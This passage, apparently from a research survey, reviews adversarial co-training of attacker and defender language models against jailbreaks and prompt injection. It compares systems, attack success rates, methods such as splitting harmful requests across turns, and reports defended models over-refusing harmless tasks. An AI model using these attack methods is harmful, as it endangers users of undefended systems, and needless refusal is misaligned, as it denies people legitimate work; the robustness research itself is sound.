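Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and attacks in images. In OpenAI's tests with multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 therefore hardly improved in an area where its attacker had trained less, though it improved clearly where the attacker was strong, as one would expect if GPT-Red's attacks caused much of the gain. This also suggests that the robustness doesn't spread far beyond the kinds of attack used in training, although OpenAI describes the jailbreak test as unfinished and its results as only a rough indication.

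A defender can also look robust because it has become less useful. OpenAI reports that general abilities were unaffected and that its tests found no over-refusal, but it gives no figures for how often the model complies with benign requests. The attack success results are therefore easier to assess than the trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI used the same approach for a later model, Astra, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Against GPT-Red's attacks in third-party content, the defender's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting the attack success rate about eighteenfold. Astra also resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than earlier models did, and OpenAI had kept the attackers in that test out of Astra's training. But OpenAI had also added new robustness training techniques, so this gain doesn't show that the original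 GPT-Red method transfers to jailbreaks.

TechRepublic pointed out that the GPT-5.6 results came from OpenAI's own tests and that independent testing was still needed. Gray Swan, the company that ran the human competition, has since independently tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. It estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, and OpenAI reports the results as 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

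This is a real improvement, but smaller than the one measured with GPT-Red. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to success rates of about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold reduction, compared with 18-fold with GPT-Red. Gray Swan also tested Astra with its safeguards enabled, so some of the difference may come from protections outside the model's own training.

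When GPT-5.6 came out, the programmer Simon Willison commented that the labs' training against prompt injection seemed to be making attacks much harder. He had just described a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6. He still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

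## Sharing weights between the roles or separating them

OpenAI trained an attacker built on its best model alongside a group of defenders. Most researchers can't afford to do this, and Liu and colleagues instead use one model for both roles. Critics argue that this weakens the attacker and leaves the defender unsafe. Defenders with their own weights scored far better in two published comparisons, but the researchers had also changed much else. In the one comparison where little else changed, most of the advantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

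### The case for one model

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses the same weights for the attacker and the defender, with different instructions for each role. Training uses 26,000 requests. The attacker rewrites half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones, and the defender gets the rest unchanged. WildGuard, a safety classifier, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. These labels determine most of the reward.

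The main practical reason to share weights is to save memory. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per trainable weight to hold the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, and a second trainable model doubles that. Both designs also need memory for the judge and the frozen reference model, so sharing saves somewhat less than half of the total.

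Liu and colleagues also see value in a model discovering its own vulnerabilities. The attacker shares the defender's knowledge and habits, so it may be good at finding requests that the defender mishandles. But the two roles may also share blind spots, since the defender gets no practice against attacks that the model can't come up with. Sharing weights also gives each role an opponent that improves as it does, which *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a study of language agents in social games, describes as an automatic curriculum.

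One model can learn from two opposed rewards only if training handles them carefully. Suppose the defender wins nine rounds out of ten, and in each round the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. The average over both roles is 0. Relative to that average, nine of the ten attacks get an advantage of −1 and only one gets +1, so in a small batch the update mostly makes the model less likely to write any of those attacks. Liu and colleagues instead subtract each role's own average from its rewards and divide by that role's standard deviation. The attacker's average is −0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so the successful attack gets an advantage of +3 and each failure gets about −0.33. They found this step critical. *Breaking the Impasse* similarly uses a separate baseline for each role.

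Liu and colleagues trained five models with Self-RedTeam, and all five became harder to attack. The most useful case is Qwen2.5-7B, because other groups trained it too. On 1,500 ready-made attacks from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, the share that drew a harmful reply fell from 27.8% to 16.1%. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, the share fell from 86.4% to 48.9%, while compliance with the harmless look-alikes fell only from 99.2% to 97.9%.

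The model also became more resistant to some attacks that search for a working prompt. PAIR, in which a language model revises its prompt after each reply, succeeded 18.5% of the time, down from 30.5%. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts through selection and mutation, succeeded 33.6% of the time, down from 55.5%. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns, still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%, a difference of only four cases out of 50.

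### Gradient conflict

The most common objection to sharing is that opposed rewards pull the same weights in opposite directions. Wen and colleagues call such conflicts inevitable.

Imagine a model with only two weights. The defender's update would move them by $g_D = (2, 1)$ and the attacker's by $g_A = (-2, 1)$. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

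$$\cos(g_A, g_D) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_D}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_D\rVert} = \frac{-4+1}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5} = -0.6$$

A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are exact opposites. Here the combined update is $(0, 2)$. The two roles' updates to the first weight cancel, so it doesn't change. The squared length of the combined update is 4, whereas two perpendicular updates of the same lengths would give 10, so the conflict reduces the squared length by 60%.

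Now suppose the attacker's update is $(-1, 2)$. The cosine is 0 and the combined update is $(1, 3)$, which moves the model as far along each role's update direction as that role's update would alone. The rewards can still be fully opposed, because interference depends on whether the two roles require conflicting changes to the same weights.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, describe how sharing weights could create a conflict. When the defender resists an attack, the update makes its safe reply more likely and the attack less likely, while a successful attack leads to an update that makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. They conclude that these updates work against each other and leave the model in a "stagnant middle ground". But the attack and the reply are different texts, written under different instructions, and a large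 network can make one more likely and the other less likely, so the algebra alone doesn't determine how much the updates interfere.

Some of the same researchers have since measured how closely the two roles' updates align. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, play both roles in 500 conversations, half with harmful goals and half with harmless ones. For each conversation, they computed the update that each role would make to the same 1.28 billion weights. The mean cosine similarity between the two updates was −0.0083, and it was negative in 66% of the conversations.

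Even unrelated updates are rarely exactly perpendicular. La Malfa and colleagues calculate that, with this many weights, a chance cosine for a single conversation has a typical size of 0.0032. Averaging over 500 conversations reduces that to about $0.0032/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.00014$, so a mean of −0.0083 is very unlikely to be due to chance. When they removed the rewards and trained each role only to make its own text more likely, the cosine rose to +0.059, which suggests that the opposed rewards cause the conflict.

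### How much a cosine of −0.0083 matters

The updates conflict, but only slightly. If two updates have equal lengths, a cosine of −0.0083 cancels 0.83% of the squared length of their combination, compared with 60% in the two-weight example. La Malfa and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.9%. A loss this small seems unlikely to ruin an attacker or a defender by itself.

The loss may be even smaller in practice, because a training step usually combines many conversations. As another control, La Malfa and colleagues compared the attacker's update from one conversation with the defender's from a different one. For harmful goals, the mean cosine was +0.00095, compared with −0.00998 when both updates came from the same conversation. A batch of $n$ conversations has $n$ pairs from the same conversation and $n(n-1)$ pairs from different ones. If the updates all have similar lengths, the overall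 agreement between the roles is proportional to

$$-0.00998\,n + 0.00095\,n(n-1),$$

which becomes positive at $n = 12$. In larger batches, the two roles would agree slightly. This is a rough calculation from two averages, but it shows that conflict within single conversations may not carry over to a full training step.

A different reward could make the conflict larger. La Malfa and colleagues gave partial credit after each turn. When they rewarded only the final verdict, the cosine for harmful goals was −0.057, almost six times as large. Self-RedTeam also scores only the outcome of an exchange, so this figure may describe it better. The conflict also varies across the network, with the cosine reaching −0.034 in one component.

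The biggest limitation is that the model they measured had never trained with shared weights, so its cosines can't show whether the conflict grows over hundreds of updates or how it affects the finished attacker and defender.

### Refusals by the attacker

Paulus and colleagues warn that a shared model may start refusing to write attacks. This is plausible because training rewards the defender for refusing harmful requests, and the attacker's instructions also contain a harmful request, so the model could learn to refuse in both roles. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker loses some reward when it refuses, because its output no longer counts as a harmful prompt. But if the attacker almost always refuses, training has few better attempts to reinforce.

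The safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B refuses to write attacks at the start of training, but this is weak evidence about whether an attacker that starts out willing would gradually start refusing later.

Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model in both roles anyway. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against it fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. A version trained only on static attacks reached 25.9%, so much of the drop could have happened without a working attacker. On HarmBench the static version did slightly better, at 13.7% against 14.4%. The learning attacker made a much larger difference on WildJailbreak for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, as described earlier. Frequent refusals by the Llama attacker would produce this pattern, but so would other weaknesses.

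There is also some evidence against widespread refusal by the attacker. Liu and colleagues check that rewrites stay faithful to the original request. A refusal to rewrite a harmful request would normally fail this check, and they report a marked drop in faithfulness only for the attacker trained alone. Counting the attacker's refusals directly throughout training would be more convincing.

### Whether a capable attacker can be a safe defender

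Paulus and colleagues also object that a model able to write attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender. This is true if a safe model must refuse to write attacks, but a model that writes them won't necessarily obey the ones it receives. Disguising a harmful request is a different task from carrying it out, and Self-RedTeam rewards the model for disguising such requests and for refusing to carry them out. The results on HarmBench and WildJailbreak suggest that the model learns this distinction to some extent.

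Even with separate weights, the defender may be able to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues' Qwen attacker and defender start from the same model, so if the attacker can write attacks well enough to begin training, the defender can too. After training, the defender may still write them unless it has also learned to refuse such requests. To compare the designs fairly, a researcher could give the attacker's instructions to a trained defender from each design and count the working attacks it writes.

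### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

Three groups have compared Self-RedTeam with systems that train the two roles separately. AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) and MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) each use two full models. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), from La Malfa and colleagues' *The Attacker in the Mirror*, freezes one base model and trains an adapter for each role. WildGuardTest is another collection of harmful prompts. The figures are attack success rates, as percentages of test prompts.

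| Comparison | Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | WildGuardTest | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| ABS (La Malfa and colleagues) | HarmBench | 23.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| ABS (La Malfa and colleagues) | WildGuardTest, disguised prompts | 27.9 | 17.8 | 16.9 |

The figures are comparable only within a row, because the groups set up their tests differently. Even the original model's HarmBench score varies by eight points.

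AdvGame and MAGIC beat Self-RedTeam by a wide margin, but not on every test. Paulus and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which are optimized against the finished defender. Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGame against one of them, GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request.

### What else changed

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its optimizer, as well as in the rewards and judge described earlier. Its optimizer, based on direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the models on pairs of better and worse texts and works well with text from slightly older versions of the models.

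Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame-GRPO, a variant closer to Self-RedTeam. It keeps the weights separate but uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the average of its group. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 14.9%, only 1.9 points lower than Self-RedTeam's, while full AdvGame's was 12.1 points lower. The 1.9 points aren't a clean estimate of the value of separate weights, because the variant and Self-RedTeam also differ in other ways and separation might help more with a more stable optimizer. Still, most of AdvGame's lead depends on something besides separate weights.

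MAGIC makes its own changes, including the attacker's initial fine-tuning and the alternating updates. Its defender is also trained on rewards from Qwen3Guard, the same model that scores the tests, whereas Self-RedTeam's defender usually trains with WildGuard. During training, Wen and colleagues also count replies that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as harmful, which probably makes the defender more cautious.

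In tests by Liu and colleagues, replacing WildGuard with Qwen3Guard as the training judge lowered Self-RedTeam's rate on HarmBench only modestly, from 16.1% to 14.2%. Removing their extra fine-tuning, which preserves conversational quality, lowered it much more, from 16.1% to 7.6%. The weights were shared in both cases, so weight sharing doesn't explain this 8.5-point difference, which is more than two thirds of the gap between Self-RedTeam and AdvGame.

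The version without the extra fine-tuning has the lower figure but gives less useful answers. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4o's, it won 20.7% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the version with the fine-tuning. Paulus and colleagues' figure of 16.8% for Self-RedTeam suggests that they tested the more conversational version. Comparisons of safety scores therefore need to account for usefulness, or a different trade-off between the two may look like a benefit of separate weights.

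### Adapters as a middle course

ABS is the closest test of separation itself. La Malfa and colleagues adapted Self-RedTeam's code and kept its prompts and judge. An adapter for Qwen2.5-7B at their smaller setting has about 80 million weights. At 16 bytes per weight, a second adapter adds only about 1.3 gigabytes, so saving memory is a weak reason to share all the weights.

The effect on the defender varied with the size of the model. These are attack success rates, in percent:

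| Model | HarmBench: Self-RedTeam | HarmBench: ABS | WildJailbreak: Self-RedTeam | WildJailbreak: ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 8.8 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 | 15.6 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.6 | 9.3 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

ABS is clearly better at 3 billion parameters and about equal at 7 billion. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam does better on both of these tests, though ABS is slightly better on some others. The abstract's claim of "consistent improvements in safety" over self-play fine-tuning therefore holds only for the smallest model.

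Even that gain may not come from separating the roles. Self-RedTeam changes every weight in the model, while ABS leaves the base model's weights unchanged. At 3 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's average score on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, while ABS stayed at 73.8%. Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged the small model, which could also have made it a worse defender. La Malfa and colleagues also claim that ABS made the 7-billion-parameter model more willing to answer harmless requests, with compliance rising from 91.2% to 91.5%, but their main results table gives 88.4% for the same test.

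The evidence for a better attacker is stronger. La Malfa and colleagues gave each trained attacker 100 harmful requests to rewrite and tested the rewrites on the original Qwen models, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. At 7 billion parameters, ABS's attacker succeeded 24% of the time and Self-RedTeam's 9%. At 3 billion, the figures were 35% and 18%. ABS's attacks were also much longer, averaging about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 7 billion parameters, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam's.

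La Malfa and colleagues then set each attacker against the other system's defender. At 7 billion parameters, ABS's attacker beat Self-RedTeam's defender 18% of the time, while Self-RedTeam's attacker beat ABS's defender 6% of the time. They conclude that Self-RedTeam's shared model is a markedly more permissive defender. However, most of this difference arises because ABS's attacker is stronger. Against the original model, ABS's attacker succeeded 24% of the time and Self-RedTeam's 9%. Self-RedTeam's defender cut the first rate by a quarter, to 18%, and ABS's defender cut the second by a third, to 6%. With 100 requests per test, these reductions are too similar to show which defender is better.

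Adapters have their own problems. Some of La Malfa and colleagues' runs collapsed into nonsense, typically a long row of exclamation marks, and the larger models needed careful tuning. In *Reflections and Fragments*, they prove that with separate adapters, under standard assumptions, a small enough training step improves the defender against the current attacker, but this doesn't imply that training will stabilize or produce a robust defender.

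Separating the roles has advantages unrelated to gradient conflict. Unlike a model that trains only against itself, a separate attacker can be larger than the defender, as in one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, or train against many different defenders at once, as Wallace and colleagues' attacker does.

### A cleaner experiment

To isolate the effect of sharing weights, a researcher would train four versions of the same starting model. The first would use one set of weights for both roles, and the second would use a full copy for each. The other two would freeze the base model and train either one adapter for both roles or a separate adapter for each. All four would use the same requests, rewards, judge, optimizer, update timing and number of conversations per role. The shared adapter would need to be twice as large as each separate one so that the two adapter versions had the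 same number of trainable weights.

Each version would need several runs, since a gap of a few points between single runs could be due to chance. The tests would need a judge not used in training, and should measure general ability and compliance with benign requests as well as attack success.

None of the comparisons above meets these conditions. ABS comes closest, but it switches from full fine-tuning to adapters at the same time as it separates the roles. Results from outside security don't settle whether sharing weights helps. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model to pose and solve formally checkable programming problems, reports that sharing helped, while earlier work on Tool-R0 found that it hurt when models learned to use software tools. Posing a problem for a solver is also less hostile than attacking a defender.

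The most informative missing run would train a single adapter for both roles, because it would differ from ABS only in not separating them. It should also take little compute. La Malfa and colleagues report that 100 training steps with their smaller adapters on Qwen2.5-7B took about two and a half hours on three GPUs.

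## What each agent may know about the other

Agents with separate weights can still be given information about each other. Telling the attacker more about the defender can make it a harder opponent, which is usually good for training. But information about the attacker makes the defender's task easier, which is often bad because the defender may come to rely on clues that a real attacker would never provide.

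### Levels of access for the attacker

The attacker's access to the defender can range from nothing to everything:

| Access | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| No feedback | Write an attack and send it blind |
| Final outcome | Count which attacks worked and write more like them |
| Full replies | See how an attack failed and revise it |
| Internal state | Follow the defender's calculations as it runs |
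| Weights | Run a private copy and work out which changes to the text push it towards a harmful reply |

Some systems fall between two levels. GPT-Red, for example, reads replies and sometimes also gets the probabilities behind them.

Even limited access can be enough to beat a well-trained opponent. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against fixed opponents in simulated games. The opponents had learned through self-play, practising against other agents that were learning the same game, and this was supposed to make them robust. The attackers had no access to their opponents' internals, but they reliably won after training for less than 3% as many steps as their opponents had, often with behaviour that looked random.

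Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured what an attacker gains from seeing its target's internal state. They trained 20 agents to play simulated football, froze them, and trained four kinds of attacker against each. The first saw only the pitch. The second also saw the target's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it would do. The third saw the pitch and the activations in the target's last layer, which the network uses to compute those probabilities and that estimate. The fourth saw all of this. The two kinds that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the first kind did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger.

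The advantage was smaller with a language model. Casper and colleagues trained attackers to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce toxic text by altering its activations. Attackers that could also see the activations learned faster, but after 150,000 steps the two groups performed about equally well. The comparison group was called "black-box" because it couldn't see the activations, but it could still change them, which few real attackers can do.

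In a third experiment, the closest to co-training, Casper and colleagues trained a simulated running robot alongside an attacker that disturbed its movements. This made the robot more robust, but letting the attacker see the robot's internal state gave no clear further benefit. The experiment used only one simple environment, so that access might still help elsewhere, but a faster-learning attacker evidently doesn't guarantee a better defender.

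Casper and colleagues also point out that this kind of access usually favours the developer, who can always look inside the model, while most outsiders can't.

### Planning ahead or reacting

Jailbreaks can take several turns, and attackers differ in whether they read the replies along the way. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, train an attacker that writes all its messages before sending the first. The multi-turn attacker of Bullwinkel and colleagues reads each reply before writing the next message, so its choice depends on its instructions $s$, its goal $o$ and the conversation so far. The planning attacker has only $s$ and $o$, and chooses all $T$ messages at once:

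$$(p_1,\dots,p_T) \sim \pi_A(\,\cdot \mid s, o).$$

The planning attacker still learns about its target during training. The training software runs each plan against a real model and scores the last reply on how well it matches the goal, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. So the attacker learns which plans tend to work, but it can't tell how a particular conversation is going.

Feng and colleagues chose this design mainly to make the search smaller. Suppose a conversation has three turns, the attacker has ten possible messages at each turn, and replies come in three kinds. An attacker that fixes its messages in advance has $10^3 = 1{,}000$ possible plans. An attacker that reacts to replies must choose an opening message, a message for each of the 3 possible first replies, and a message for each of the 9 possible pairs of replies, which makes 13 choices and $10^{13}$ possible strategies.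 Reacting can also lead an attacker off course. After a few polite deflections, a conversation meant to extract hacking instructions may turn into a discussion of the ethics of hacking.

The best reacting attacker can't be worse than the best planner, because it could always ignore the replies. Training may not find it, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the two methods using attackers built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are attack success rates, as percentages of harmful goals:

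| Target | HarmBench: reacts | HarmBench: plans | AdvBench: reacts | AdvBench: plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0 | 84.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 82.0 | 71.5 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.0 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 96.6 |

Both attackers trained on goals from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the planner usually did better on that benchmark. The reacting attacker won every comparison on HarmBench, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that reacting generalizes better to unfamiliar goals. But they trained their attacker against GPT-4.1 and scored every turn, while Feng and colleagues trained theirs against much smaller Llama models and scored only the last reply. Either difference could explain the result. A fairer test would be to retrain the reacting attacker with the replies blanked out.

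It is also unclear how much a defender gains from practising against an attacker that reacts. Bullwinkel and colleagues report safety results for co-trained defenders, but those defenders faced only single-message attacks.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so that only the key has to stay secret. Security engineers now apply this principle to defences in general.

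Applied to co-training, it implies that hiding the defender from the attacker can make the defender look stronger than it is. Let $V_k(D)$ be the success rate of the best possible attacker with access level $k$ against defender $D$, with the levels numbered from 0 (no feedback) to 4 (weights). If each level includes the access below it, an attacker can always ignore the extra information, so

$$V_0(D) \le V_1(D) \le V_2(D) \le V_3(D) \le V_4(D).$$

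Suppose a guard leaves one of a building's ten doors unlocked each night, using a fixed rule based on the date to choose which one. An intruder who tries one door at random gets in one night in ten, but one who knows the rule gets in every night. Tests with only the first intruder would show the guard succeeding 90% of the time and miss the weakness. Co-training can preserve this kind of weakness because the defender practises only on attacks that its opponent finds.

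The inequality applies to the best possible attackers, but a trained attacker may do worse with more information because it has more to search through. A careful developer would therefore train attackers at several levels of access and judge the defender by its worst result. The tests in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) follow the same logic, using reinforcement learning to train a new attacker directly on each defended model.

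A language model has nothing quite like a cipher's key. A company can keep the weights of a hosted model secret, but if they leak, it can't replace them as easily as it could replace a key. Developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen publish the weights, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker has full access to those models.

The opposing argument is that training should concentrate on attacks that can occur in practice. Wallace and colleagues restrict their attacker for this reason. Someone who controls a web page can change its text but not how the assistant's search tool works. Such limits are compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, which concerns what the attacker knows, not what it can change.

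The two considerations do conflict when an attack depends on information that no outsider could have. An attacker with access to the defender's weights might find a string of nonsense that works on only one version of the model. Feng and colleagues note that attacks optimized this way take a lot of computing power and transfer poorly. Training on many of them could use up computing power that would be more useful for training on attacks people are likely to send.

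For a hosted model, it seems sensible to let the attacker read full replies and make many queries, but strictly limit what it can change. Simulated networks often restrict what each agent knows too, since real intruders and defenders each see only part of a network.

### Hidden reasoning

Liu and colleagues hide each agent's reasoning from the other, but the argument for doing so is different for each agent. The defender shouldn't see the attacker's reasoning because real attackers don't send their private plans along with their attacks. A defender that could read those plans in training might learn to look for them instead of studying the attack, and would then perform poorly after release, when it no longer has them.

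Hiding the defender's reasoning from the attacker makes the defender's task easier. This is realistic if the finished product also hides its reasoning, but Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works, is a reason to also test the defender against an attacker that can see its reasoning.

Liu and colleagues credit hidden reasoning with making defenders less likely to refuse harmless requests. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance was 0.528 without reasoning and 0.936 with their full method. But the full method also includes extra fine-tuning that preserves conversational quality. They report the two steps separately for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its compliance was 0.948 without reasoning, 0.955 with reasoning, and 0.969 with both reasoning and fine-tuning, so two thirds of the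 small gain came with the fine-tuning. The experiment removes reasoning altogether, so it can't show whether hiding it is better than revealing it.

### Harmless requests and warnings

The defender also gets no warning that an attack is under way. If it did, it could refuse whenever the warning appeared and would not learn to recognize attacks. Training only on attacks creates much the same problem, because the defender can then succeed by refusing everything.

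Harmless requests help because, under Liu and colleagues' rewards, they lower the score of a defender that refuses everything. Suppose the defender gains 1 point if its reply is safe and loses 1 if it isn't, and gains or loses another point depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. A defender that refuses everything gets 2 points for each harmful request and 0 for each harmless one. It averages the maximum of 2 if every request is harmful, but only 1 if half are harmless. A defender that handles every request correctly averages 2 in both cases.

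The defender could also learn to tell harmless requests from harmful ones by their style. Liu and colleagues have the attacker rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious, so the defender can't learn to treat everything the attacker writes as harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave harmless requests unchanged, so their defender could learn to do this.

Some of their results fit this explanation. After co-training against the larger attacker, compliance fell by 10.4 percentage points on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which imitate the style of jailbreaks, but by only 2.0 points on XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous but use plainer language. Liu and colleagues' defender, built on the same Qwen model, lost only 1.3 points on WildJailbreak, but it also let through many more harmful prompts, so it may have just been less cautious.

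### Recognizing the training setup

A defender might learn other features of its training setup instead of how to recognize attacks. The clearest evidence comes from models fine-tuned on fixed, labelled examples, where attacks often come late in the prompt. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences trained this way, StruQ and SecAlign. They gave the models prompts containing two harmless exam questions to see whether the models would refuse the second because of its position. On questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without the defence, the rates were 0.5% and 4%.

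Li and colleagues also found that a single word common in attacks could raise refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while similar technical words had no such effect. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examines the same problem in detectors, separate programs that screen text for prompt injections. They also block harmless text, and earlier research traced these errors to attack-like words.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested the defences on 97 harmless tasks that required a model to use software tools. At the first step, before reading any outside content that could contain an attack, the original Llama 3 model produced a valid action 96.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for SecAlign and 22.7% for StruQ. SecAlign's failures were refusals, as one would expect from an overcautious defender. Most of StruQ's were malformed commands, which suggests that StruQ damaged the model's ability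 to use tools.

Some of Li and Zhao's results are less severe than their conclusion that defence training "systematically destroys agent competence". The StruQ model, which could retry after a failed step, eventually completed 80.4% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% for the original model. Meta SecAlign, another version of the defence, produced a valid first action 94.8% of the time and completed 85.6% of the tasks. The shortcut is therefore avoidable, at least on these tasks.

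None of these defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning. Co-training should weaken shortcuts based on wording, because the attacker gets more reward when it avoids words that give it away. But it can't remove clues that the attacker doesn't control. For example, if the software always puts attacks in the last document, the defender can learn to distrust that document however much the attacker varies its text. Developers can make this less likely by putting harmless instructions and edits in the same places as attacks. They can also test the finished defender for this shortcut by moving the same text elsewhere.

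### Why a fixed window is not enough

The defender may need to remember earlier messages to recognize an attack, because an attacker can split a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender that sees only a fixed number of recent prompts can't, in general, be both perfectly safe and useful.

Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt with a chatbot as the guide. Each visitor scans a ticket, which sends the message "red team" or "blue team". The visitor then asks when the café closes, where the lockers are, and what is behind the blue curtain. The blue team needs the last answer as a hint, but giving it to the red team would ruin the game. The chatbot can see only the three most recent messages.

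By the time the visitor asks about the curtain, the message naming the team has dropped out of view. The chatbot sees exactly the same text from both teams, so it must answer both with the same probability $p$:

$$P(\text{game ruined} \mid \text{red}) = p, \qquad P(\text{hint given} \mid \text{blue}) = p.$$

The chatbot is perfectly safe only if $p = 0$, but then the blue team never gets its hint. If the museum accepts a 1% risk of ruining the game, the blue team gets the hint only 1% of the time. A window of four messages would solve the problem here, but it would fail if someone asked one more question about the café. The same argument applies to any fixed window shorter than the conversation. It also applies to an attacker with no feedback, since the visitors send the same messages whatever the chatbot replies.

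The theorem doesn't mean that a limited window causes trouble in every conversation, and it assumes the window contains only the user's prompts. If the chatbot could see its own recent replies, it could carry the information forward by beginning each one with "Hello, red team". Ordinary chatbots see their own replies, so the theorem applies more directly to safety filters that check only the latest prompts.

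La Malfa and colleagues' solution is a "watchman", a running record of whatever matters for safety. The museum's chatbot would only need to remember which team it was talking to. Other cases need more memory. If harm requires all of $m$ separate pieces, in any order, an exact record may have to distinguish $2^m$ combinations. For 20 pieces that is about a million, although 20 yes-or-no entries are enough to record which combination has occurred.

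The harder problem is deciding what to record and when an answer would be dangerous. If the watchman misses a dangerous point with probability at most $\delta$ per turn, the chance of failure over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$, so a 1% error rate means at most a 10% chance of failure over ten turns. $\delta$ has to be the worst-case error rate rather than the average, because an attacker can steer the conversation towards rare cases that the watchman misses.

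La Malfa and colleagues leave the training of practical watchmen to future work. They instead co-trained ordinary defenders against attackers that split up harmful goals. On goals kept out of training, an untrained attacker's success rate fell from 17.0% to 7.7% against a Qwen model and from 63.0% to 48.5% against Google's Gemma 4. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.3% for Qwen and 5.8% for Gemma.

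## Why the trained attacker is kept from release

The main reason for keeping a trained attacker private is that an attacker good enough to train a strong defender can also break systems that never had such training. The argument is that training gives the attacker skills the original model lacked, and that these skills also work on other systems. Anyone who obtained the attacker could therefore harm people who had nothing to do with the training. Some parts of this argument have better support than others, and not every developer keeps its attacker private.

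### How much ability training adds

Withholding a trained attacker achieves little if an equally good one is available elsewhere. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured what training adds by giving each original model the same attack instructions as its trained version. The figures are success rates against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench's harmful goals, in percent:

| Attacker | Before training | After training |
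|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 29.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, up to five messages | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (reasoning model), one message | 0.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one message | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, up to five messages | 60.0 | 91.0 |

The gains from training are large, but the 14-billion-parameter model already succeeded 60% of the time with five messages and no training. The reasoning model gained the most. Reasoning models often identify the task as adversarial and censor their output, but this one stopped doing so after about ten training steps.

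Removing a model's refusals takes less work than training an attacker, but it doesn't teach the model to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B model with its refusals removed, and its attacks succeeded about 14% of the time. A version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without its safety training reached 55% with five messages, slightly below the original's 60%.

The trained attacker did not consistently beat published attack methods. Paulus and colleagues gave it ten attempts at each HarmBench test request. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded on 55.6% of requests, compared with 45.0% for PAIR, 48.8% for a related search method called TAP, and 61.6% for GCG. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 34.4%, less than any of the three. Someone who downloaded this attacker would mainly save time, because it writes each attack in one go instead of searching for one.

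The case for withholding GPT-Red is stronger, because it did better than both human attackers and a GPT-5.5 model with the same access to the defender.

### Whether the ability carries over to other systems

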